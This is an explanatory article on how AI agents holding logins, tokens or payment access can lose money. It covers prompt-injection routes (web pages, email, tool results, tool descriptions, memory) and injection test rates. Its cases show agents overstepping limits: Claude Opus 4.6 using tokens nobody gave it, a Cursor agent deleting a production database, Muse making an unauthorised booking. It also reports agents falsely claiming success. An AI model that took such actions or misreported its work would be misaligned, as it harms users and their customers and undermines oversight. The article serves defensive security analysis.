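# How AI agents with credentials or payment access can cause financial loss in several steps, and how those paths are mapped

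## Agents, credentials and the ways money can be lost

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. While a chatbot can help someone draft an email, an agent can read a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to answer and send the reply on its own, as in the example in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). People now connect agents to mailboxes, shops, cloud computing accounts and payment cards, because without such connections an agent can do little beyond giving advice. These connections also allow an agent to lose its user's money, through its own mistake or because an outsider has steered it. The loss may take several steps, none of them alarming on its own, and security researchers have methods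 for tracing those steps in advance.

### How an agent works

An agent's language model produces only text. The software around it gives the model a list of tools, which are functions that open a web page, run code, query a database, send an email or make a payment. When the model writes a correctly formatted request for one of these functions (a tool call), the software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) divides this cycle into four stages: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. (SoK, short for "systematization of knowledge", is the security field's name for a review that organizes scattered findings into one framework.) The cycle repeats until the agent has met its goal, used up its budget or refused to continue.

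Between calls, the agent relies on its memory, which holds the conversation, intermediate results and working notes. Some agents also keep a long-term store, so a detail the user mentioned once can shape a task weeks later. This is convenient, but the detail may be out of date by then.

An agent receives everything as text. The user's request, a web page, a stranger's email and the result of the last tool call can all appear together in the model's input, and the model does not reliably distinguish instructions from other content. Prompt injection exploits this weakness through text in the content an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and having other software validate its output before anything runs. For tool calls, an authorization check outside the model does this by allowing or refusing each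 call under fixed rules.

### Where the authority comes from

A tool call to a shop or a bank usually needs a credential, which is a password, key, token or saved login that lets its holder act on an account. The most familiar kind is the saved login, where the agent opens a browser and software fills in the username and password, as a password manager would. Programs that communicate directly tend to use an API token, a string of characters sent with each request to identify the account (an API is the interface a service offers to other programs). With delegated access, the user signs in at the service itself, which then issues the agent a token with limited powers, so the agent never needs the password.

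An agent may pay with a card the user has already saved, a card number made for one purchase, or a digital wallet. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can pay through Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can use any payment method the customer has stored there. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. Other agents have far wider powers. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in commerce conducted by agents, reports that OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, can give the model direct control of the private keys to a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever controls a private key can generally spend what the wallet holds. Common technical rules for how agents pay, known as agent payment protocols, are still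 at an early stage.

A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits. As an example of a narrow scope, the technology site Android Authority reports that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts in the financial accounts a user connects but cannot change anything in them. In Muse, the user decides whether the agent can only read email or also send it.

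Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Mao and colleagues apply it to agents by calling for permissions limited to one narrow task instead of standing authority over a whole wallet or account. The rule is harder to follow with agents. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so its owner can list what it needs. An agent works out its steps as it goes, and a user who wants to avoid interruptions has a reason to grant too many permissions at the start.

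Even a well-chosen scope doesn't determine whose wishes a program carries out. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler could also write to the system's billing file, where it recorded the computing time each job used, but ordinary users could not. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging text overwrite the billing data, according to the University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides on the case, *Confused Deputy*.

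A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The Tymshare compiler held authority from both the user and the administrator, and it applied the administrator's authority to the user's request. Nobody stole a password, and the access check worked as designed. An agent with a mailbox and a payment card is in much the same position, but it is more vulnerable because it can pick up instructions from any text it reads, whereas the compiler got its instructions from a typed command.

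Companies now advertise safeguards that hide credentials from agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), for example, states that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods, because they are kept in separate storage that lets the agent use them. This should make passwords harder to steal through the agent, but it does not address the confused deputy problem, since an agent can misuse a password it cannot see. Meta addresses that problem with a second agent, the Sentinel, which must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet and asks the user for permission when necessary.

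### From a wrong step to a loss

A loss path is a sequence of steps from a first error or attack to a loss of money, and it has three parts. First, the agent makes a mistake, such as misreading a page, relying on an outdated note or obeying a planted instruction. Second, the agent's credentials determine the mistake's reach, meaning the accounts and functions it can affect. Third, in the conversion step, an action such as making a payment, leaving a metered service running or deleting a ledger turns the mistake into a cost. A path is accidental when it needs only the agent's own mistake, and adversarial when someone deliberately starts or steers it. Reach and conversion may be identical in both cases, so limiting what the agent's credentials can do helps against both mistakes and attacks.

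Suppose a parent asks an agent to reorder a child's school shoes. The agent is allowed to read the parent's email, use the parent's login at the shop, and pay with a saved card once the parent approves the total. It finds last year's receipt in the email and copies the size, which is now too small. The shop's default delivery address is still the family's old flat, where other people now live, and the agent leaves it unchanged. The total looks right, so the parent approves it, and the family pays for shoes that don't fit and will go to the wrong address.

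Each of those permissions was reasonable to give. With only email access, the agent could have reported the wrong size without losing any money. With only the shop login, it would have left a basket waiting for checkout, and with only the card, it would have paid for whatever the parent had picked. The loss required all three permissions, but the parent had considered them one at a time. A person who grants an agent ten permissions makes ten decisions, but those permissions form 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations. Most of these will be harmless, but reviewing each permission separately cannot show which combinations are harmful.

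Mao and colleagues split an agent system into layers, including the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of funds and the settlement of payments. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether a compromise of the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second's defences. For example, a payment system that reliably rejects forged cards may still accept a genuine card from an agent that has misunderstood its task. Attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps that would together produce a harmful outcome, extend this analysis to longer chains.

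The loss takes one of four forms. An unwanted purchase is an order that the user did not ask for, or one with the wrong item, quantity or seller. The buyer at least has something to return, and Meta advertises no-fee returns on eligible purchases that Muse makes through Link. A misdirected transfer, in which the agent sends money to the wrong recipient or in the wrong amount, is usually worse because no goods come in exchange and some payment rails (the systems that move the money, such as card networks, bank transfers and blockchains) cannot reverse a completed payment. This can happen without an attacker, as Mao and colleagues point out, because an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still issue the wrong transaction, for instance by converting units incorrectly.

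Some services, such as cloud servers, paid data feeds and language models, charge by usage. An agent that repeats a failing step on them keeps adding small charges to the bill, and there is no single payment that a person could refuse. Dehghantanha lists running up such bills deliberately among attackers' goals and calls it "Denial of Cash", after the denial-of-service attacks that overload a website with traffic.

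Destroying or corrupting business records involves no payment, but it loses money later, when the data has to be restored or invoices never go out. Tymshare's billing file was one such record. Agents can damage private files in the same way. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted about an OpenClaw agent that deleted files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

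Only purchases and transfers involve a payment step. Requiring the user to approve every payment can catch some of these, but it doesn't prevent metered bills or damaged records.

### How much an agent may do alone

Approval rules differ from one agent to the next, and Mao and colleagues sort agents that handle money into four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
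| 0: advisory | Analyses data and makes recommendations | Take every action themselves |
| 1: supervised | Proposes transactions, and carries out pre-approved types within strict limits | Approve the exceptions |
| 2: delegated | Carries out a broad range of transactions within set policies | Review from time to time |
| 3: fully autonomous | Runs a portfolio or a financial operation | Set goals and constraints |

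Their review focuses on delegated and fully autonomous agents, which in their view bring risks that supervised settings do not have. They define an "autonomous financial agent" as one that operates without human approval of each transaction. Muse does not meet this definition when it shops, because Meta requires separate approval for each purchase, even when the customer has connected the shop and saved a card (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

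For household losses, this boundary seems to overstate the protection that approval provides. GeekRadar observes that the right price for the wrong shoe size is still a plausible total, and a person who glances at the total will probably accept it. A single product can also operate at more than one level. Axios reports that Muse asks before sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. The same agent can therefore be supervised at the checkout but closer to delegated while filling the basket, which is where the shoe order went wrong.

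### Consumer agents that can buy things

Agents with this kind of access reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September for subscribers on its $100-a-month plan. On 2 December it opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and extended them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, writes that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. They also act unprompted. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

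Muse is free for most uses and spread quickly. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) reports that the figure had passed 11 million by 9 November. Muse launched in Britain later that month.

The number of accounts overstates use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. The number who have connected a payment method matters more for financial loss, but these figures don't include it. In *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026), PYMNTS expected that persuading shoppers to hand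 over their passwords, inbox and payment method would be harder than getting them to install the app.

Early evidence also suggests that approval does not always work as Meta describes. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports that some Meta employees said Muse had taken actions they did not request, including an unauthorised booking.

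## How a loss path starts: mistakes with unfamiliar tools, and planted instructions

When a developer connects an agent to a new tool, the language model receives a short text with the tool's name, a description of its purpose and its parameters, which are the values the model must supply, such as an amount and a recipient. The model normally doesn't see the code behind the tool, so it has to infer the details of how the tool works from this text and from similar tools in its training data. The resulting call may run and still do the wrong thing.

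Suppose a small firm connects its agent to invoicing software that has a tool called "close account". The agent finds the same customer listed twice and closes one entry. Closing an account in this software also writes off its unpaid invoices. The developer knew this but left it out of the tool's description. A new bookkeeper could make the same mistake on screen, but the screen would probably show the unpaid balance near the button. The agent sends its request directly to the software and sees only the reply, a message that the account has closed.

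### Mistakes that need no attacker

Agents can also make mistakes with tools whose purpose is clear. Many payment interfaces expect a whole number in the currency's smallest unit, so $50 becomes 5000. An agent that writes 5000 for an interface that expects dollars pays a hundred times too much. The yen has no smaller unit in use, so an agent that multiplies every amount by 100 will overpay a Japanese supplier by the same factor. Cryptocurrencies invite similar errors because the number of decimal places varies by token. The wrong figure is still a valid amount, so a check for valid amounts won't catch it.

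An agent can apply a correct action too widely when a condition is missing. In SQL, the standard language for databases, a command to change records normally includes a condition specifying which ones. Without it, the database changes every record in the table. An agent asked to mark one invoice as paid could then mark them all, and the firm would stop chasing its debtors. People also leave conditions out of their requests. Someone who asks an agent to pay this month's bills may assume that it will hold off on a disputed one.

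Sometimes the agent repeats an action that already worked. Suppose it pays a supplier and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again, the supplier may be paid twice. Many payment services guard against this by letting the caller attach a unique reference to each request and ignoring a second request with the same reference. But the agent may make up a new reference for its second attempt, especially if it has restarted and has no record of the first.

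The opposite error is to report success when the action has failed. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a developer's log of every notable failure by a coding agent. In 27 of the 56 incidents logged over two weeks, the agent claimed that something worked when it did not. The share stayed close to half in both weeks, even though Meiklejohn kept adding guardrails. The log covers only one person's software work, and it can't be used to estimate how often an agent fails because it records only failures. The same error would be easy to miss in a payment task. A user who hears that the agent has paid the tax bill has no reason to pay it, and the penalty arrives months later.

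### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde lost track of what it owned and gave away cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on paper. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built it on the OpenClaw framework and given it an X account, access to trading systems and a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency. The aim was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, and Pash told the agent to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

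Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a token named after the agent, and assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. LOBSTAR was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on online attention, and the agent attracted a lot of attention. It often picked out people who begged for money in its replies, bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to them with a mocking comment.

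On 22 February a user called Treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent tried to send roughly that much but instead sent all 52,439,283 LOBSTAR it held, according to *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026). Nobody had to approve the transfer, and transfers on Solana can't be reversed.

In a post that the news site HodlFM (2026) reproduces, an X user called Branch suggested that the agent was trying to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent 1,000 times as many because it mishandled the decimal places. LOBSTAR has six decimal places, so software that assumed nine, the number SOL has, would send exactly 1,000 times too many. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives 52,439 tokens as the intended amount without mentioning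 that it was a guess.

Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, gave a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The trouble began hours before the transfer, when the agent stopped responding. Its conversation contained a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters, and the model provider rejected any request that included it. When a conversation gets long, OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save anything important to a file, then has it summarise the older messages. Neither step could happen because both needed the model to respond. Pash had to start a new session, which erased the conversation but kept the files.

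The files held the agent's personality, its notes and a list of its tools. They did not mention the 52 million tokens, because the agent had learned about those during the lost conversation and never written them down. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old transcripts. From these it picked up its habit of buying tokens for beggars, but did not learn what its wallet held. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR for Treasure David and only then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed they all came from the purchase it had just made, and sent them. Pash blamed the loss on "a two-hundred-character limit on a tool name".

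The decimal error and the lost wallet state, which Chloe lists as separate failures, are better understood as rival explanations of the amount sent, since an agent that mistakes its whole balance for its latest purchase would send everything without a decimal error. Pash's version, the lost wallet state, also fits the amount better, because multiplying the right amount by 1,000 would have matched the agent's entire holding only by coincidence. Branch's arithmetic is loose too. At the values news sites reported, a thousandth of the transfer was worth between $250 and $442, while 4 SOL was worth about $320 by Pash's figure and $366 by Branch's. Pash could read the agent's transcripts, whereas Branch worked backwards from the public record of the transfer. Pash's account is still an owner's explanation of his own mistake, and some X users suspected a publicity stunt, though HodlFM found no public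 confirmation of that.

The agent had enough information to catch the error even after the restart. If $300 had bought 52 million tokens, each would have cost less than a thousandth of a cent, but the market price was around half a cent or more. Checking the balance before and after the purchase would also have revealed the error.

The size of the loss is harder to establish. ForkLog (2026), another cryptocurrency news site, valued the tokens at about $250,000, while HodlFM put them at $441,788 and Pash at roughly $450,000. These are paper values, which multiply the number of tokens by the latest price. Treasure David sold all of them within about fifteen minutes and received only around $40,000, or between 9% and 16% of the two news sites' valuations, because there were few buyers and the sale drove the price down. Pash would probably have received no more if he had tried to sell everything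 that afternoon.

The story then drew in traders and the price recovered, and SolanaFloor later valued the same tokens at almost $550,000. Each trade in LOBSTAR paid a fee into the agent's wallet. Pash writes that by the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000, six times what he had put in. The most useful estimate of the loss seems to be $40,000, because someone actually received that amount.

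The loss followed an accidental path rather than an attack, although a stranger's message set off the transfer. Treasure David asked for 4 SOL, and the agent was already giving similar sums to other people. Without the agent's own error, the episode would have cost about $300, far less than the actual loss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps a public database of AI incidents, lists the case as *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*. Its AI-generated summary attributes the transfer to the agent misreading the request. Neither Pash nor Branch thought that was the cause, and anyone who relied on the entry would work on how agents read messages instead of fixing the restart problem.

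### Planted instructions

An adversarial path can start with prompt injection. Dehghantanha distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions to the agent, from indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves them in material the agent will read later. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for a personal agent because strangers usually cannot give it instructions directly but can easily place text where it will read it.

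Web pages are the most obvious route for planted instructions. An agent that compares prices reads pages controlled by their owners and may also read reviews that anyone can post. The planted text can be invisible to a person viewing the page. Email is easier for an attacker, who needs only the user's address. An agent that checks the inbox unprompted will read the message even if the user hasn't opened it. Attached documents, such as PDF invoices, can carry planted instructions too.

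Planted instructions can also reach the agent through tool results, which people tend to trust more. The results of a calendar search or database query seem to come from the user's own systems, but they may contain text that an outsider wrote, such as the title of a meeting invitation. An attacker can also plant text by breaking into a connected service or by getting a few documents into a collection that the agent searches for answers.

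Tool descriptions can carry instructions too. An agent has to read the description to know what the tool does, so a dishonest supplier can influence the agent before it uses the tool. Dehghantanha places this supplier in a separate class of attacker, along with anyone who tampers with a component the agent depends on. An example is an add-on that looks like a calculator but takes unauthorised actions with the agent's privileges when a certain request triggers it.

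If an agent keeps long-term notes, it may save a planted instruction from a page or email as a fact or a preference and act on it in a later session. The user then has no reason to connect the strange behaviour with something the agent read weeks earlier.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers can sometimes exploit loosely written instructions to an agent without planting any of their own. The team built an investment assistant that could look up news, run code and trade shares. It made two versions with the same functions on different open-source frameworks, and tried nine attack scenarios on both. The researchers traced most of the weaknesses to insecure design and badly configured tools rather than to the framework. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI systems, and Unit 42 attacked an assistant it had built itself, so the work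 shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### Why filters cannot catch everything

The usual first defence is a filter, a program that scans incoming text for planted instructions before the agent acts on it. Filters stop many attacks, but they have to detect instructions by their meaning. The same instruction can take endless forms, so an attacker whose first wording fails can try another.

Filters also have to let ordinary instructions through, such as a bill due on Friday or a colleague's request for a file. An agent that ignored every request would be useless for handling email, so the filter has to separate out the requests the user would want the agent to act on. That depends on things outside the message, such as whether the user has ever dealt with the sender.

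A stricter filter also blocks more harmless messages. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 messages, ten of which contain planted instructions, and the filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless messages. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also block about 100 harmless messages. Users who keep missing real bills this way may loosen the filter or turn it off. A 99% catch rate is also optimistic, because an attacker who can test messages against the filter will send only those that get through.

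Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to keep instructions apart from other text. Developers can label outside content and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but this works only if the model ignores them every time. Dehghantanha concludes that such measures help but are "not yet reliable", and advises people who run agents to assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the technology site The Decoder.

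### How often agents take the wrong first step

Early tests used simulated tools so that mistakes would do no real harm. In ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, one language model simulated the tools while another acted as the agent. The 144 test cases covered 36 sets of tools, and in each case a well-meaning user left out something important. A third model judged whether the agent had done anything risky. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. This figure is approximate, because human reviewers agreed that only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be failures in real use.

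Debenedetti and colleagues did similar work on planted instructions with AgentDojo in 2024. Its agents carried out 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, chat channels, travel sites and bank accounts, with planted text meant to divert them. The banking part paired each of 16 ordinary tasks with each of nine attacker goals, for 144 combinations. AgentDojo scored both whether the attacker succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that refused every task would be safe but useless. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

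More recent figures, mostly on injection, come from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how many tries the attacker gets. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reports, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

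By July, Anthropic was reporting much lower rates. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), reports that no attack worked in a browser test with 129 scenarios. It also gives results from a broader injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 on that test, a month after Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score yet.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
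|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.6% |
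| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

In the Gray Swan rows, the attack success rate falls by almost two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. These rows cannot be compared with the Opus 4.6 rows, which come from different tests with different numbers of attempts.

The screen results show how much persistence matters. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. In the test, reaching that rate took 200 tries, which suggests that some situations were easy to exploit and that almost every attempt failed in others. An attacker who can look for the easy situations will do better than the average implies. The safeguards reduced the final rate by roughly a quarter, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded more often than not.

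The result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly have produced it if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. Real attackers don't choose at random, and they can study a model for months after its release. However, most web pages contain no attack, so an ordinary user's risk on any one page is far below the rates in these tests.

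Anthropic reports in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) that the model, an upgrade to Opus 5, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This may not affect a person who uses their own agent to shop. It matters more to a business whose agent takes requests from the public, because the attacker can be a customer.

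OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed a similar pattern. It rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Those are the routes an outsider can use against someone else's agent. OpenAI says its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

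Tests with a fixed list of attacks can miss problems that nobody thought to include. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers instead searched for failures without a fixed list, by impersonating people, pressuring the agents, trying to exhaust their resources and planting instructions in files and memory. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, modified files, got stuck repeating an action and used up computing resources without limit. This approach is good at finding new failures because one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but it gives no success rate to compare with those in the system cards.

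## How an agent's reach grows through connected credentials

An agent's credentials limit how much money a wrong first step can cost. They usually allow far more than the task requires, and their owner may not know how much more.

### Why agents hold more authority than a task needs

An agent that uses a saved login can do everything the website lets the user do while logged in. Someone who sends an agent to an electricity supplier's website to download a bill also gives it the power to change the bank details, switch the tariff and close the account. Few companies offer a separate login that can only download bills, because they designed their accounts for people, who don't normally take unrelated actions such as closing the account when they want a bill.

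An agent can also use one person's permissions on behalf of a group. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The officer can look up everyone's salary, so the agent can too, and it may reveal the figures to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, here with many people instructing the agent.

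Tokens should give narrower access than logins, because the owner can often choose a scope when creating one, but they can still give an agent more access than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can change things. It needs only two tools to summarise the open issues in a single repository, and neither has to change anything.

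An attacker can exploit permissions that an agent doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A single token gave the agent all three parts of what security specialists call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders, and a way to send information out. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the attack.

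The narrower token may not suit the agent's next task. Fixing software that won't build means writing code, and the job after that may involve another repository. The owner of a general-purpose agent therefore has to choose between a broad token and a stream of permission requests, which people rarely refuse. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably sensible, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but approving nearly every request won't keep an agent's authority small. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers are also tempted to give an agent broad access from the start.

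Even a carefully chosen scope usually covers a type of action rather than a specific task. OAuth is the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let one app use their account at another. Its usual scopes let a user authorize payments in general, but not only one specific payment. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent with a limit of $500 per transaction to pay $100. The agent could wrongly pay $499 and still be within its limit.

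Users and programs had more permissions than they needed long before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that users and programs on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that judged 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows to be over-privileged. Most of these excess permissions cause no trouble because nobody uses them. A backup script with permission to delete a database will keep making backups, but an agent may try any permission it has, especially when its usual method fails.

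### How agents use and find spare authority

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested this tendency with simulated tools. Each task came with several tools that could complete it alone, some with more privileges than the task required, and in some runs a tool failed temporarily. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. These rates may not apply to ordinary work, because the runs lasted only five turns and real tools can seldom replace one another so completely.

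Not knowing which tools are powerful seems to explain only part of why models choose over-privileged ones. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this by running the same scenarios on eight models, with and without labels showing each tool's privilege. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, though, they mainly delayed the switch to a stronger tool until the standard ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped further, but at best 51.1% of scenarios ended in success without a risky tool, up from 18.8%.

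In these experiments the researchers chose the agent's tools, but an agent in real use can also find credentials that nobody meant it to have. Programmers often keep tokens in files so that their scripts can use them, and an agent that can read the files can use the tokens too.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two incidents from internal use before the model's release. In one, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it wasn't logged in. Instead of prompting the user to log in, it searched an internal system and used a token it had identified as somebody else's. In the other, the model needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for this. It found a token for the messaging service Slack on the computer and used it to post a question to a help bot in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic also ran an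 automated monitor over about a tenth of the model's actions in internal coding work and found occasional similar cases.

Some credentials give access to others. A mailbox receives password-reset messages for many of its owner's accounts. A cloud account may store the keys that a company's software uses to reach its database and payment provider, and a password manager stores logins. A list of the user's connected accounts can therefore badly understate what the agent can access, so security teams compute the agent's reach instead of relying on the list.

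In April 2026, an attacker broke into Vercel, a company that hosts websites, through a chain of this sort. According to Vercel (2026), the breach began with a compromise of Context.ai, an AI tool that one Vercel employee used. The attacker then got into the employee's Google work account, then the employee's Vercel account, and eventually customers' stored settings, which can include API keys and database passwords. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects would not be enough, because a stolen key may keep working until its owner replaces it. Although an intruder caused this breach, the links between the accounts would be the same for an agent acting by mistake.

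### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company. Car-rental firms use its software to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in a post on X that begins "An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data".

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without being asked to delete anything, decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

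The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it covered the whole account. He writes that he didn't know this because Railway gave no warning when he made it. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold production data, the live records that the rental firms relied on.

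The backups also seemed to be gone, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. By Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers had no account in the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them.

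PocketOS had its data back by Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane, according to both men in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The rental firms had waited much longer than that. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything.

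Railway gave its own account the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token with Railway's widest scope on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab admits that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's dashboard, but a deletion sent through the API took effect at once. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane believed they were gone, with good reason, because Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

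Railway's post therefore supports the central facts. The credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the events at the rental desks come from Crane's account, and press reports such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* took them from his post. Crane was angry with both suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. Railway used its post to recommend its own products for agents.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he published its answer, which he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether production used the same volume. It also wrote that it had broken a rule against irreversible actions. The rule it quoted concerns commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, so deleting a database violates its intent but not its wording.

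This explanation is better evidence of what the agent did than of why it did it. The agent could presumably review its commands and see that none of them checked the volume. But a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the decision.

### The agent's decision, the token and the backups

The agent's decision was bad regardless of what the token allowed, because it responded to a credential problem by deleting storage and used a token nobody had given it. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described the same behavior of searching for tokens. The system card also reported that Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions, in tests that included deleting data volumes. Both findings can be true, because a model that is safer on average can still delete a database once enough people are using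 it.

Cooper described the agent to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, rejected the word "rogue" but asked why anyone gave an agent production credentials, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Both men assume that somebody gave the agent the token. By Crane's account, nobody did so knowingly; he stored it in a file that the agent could read.

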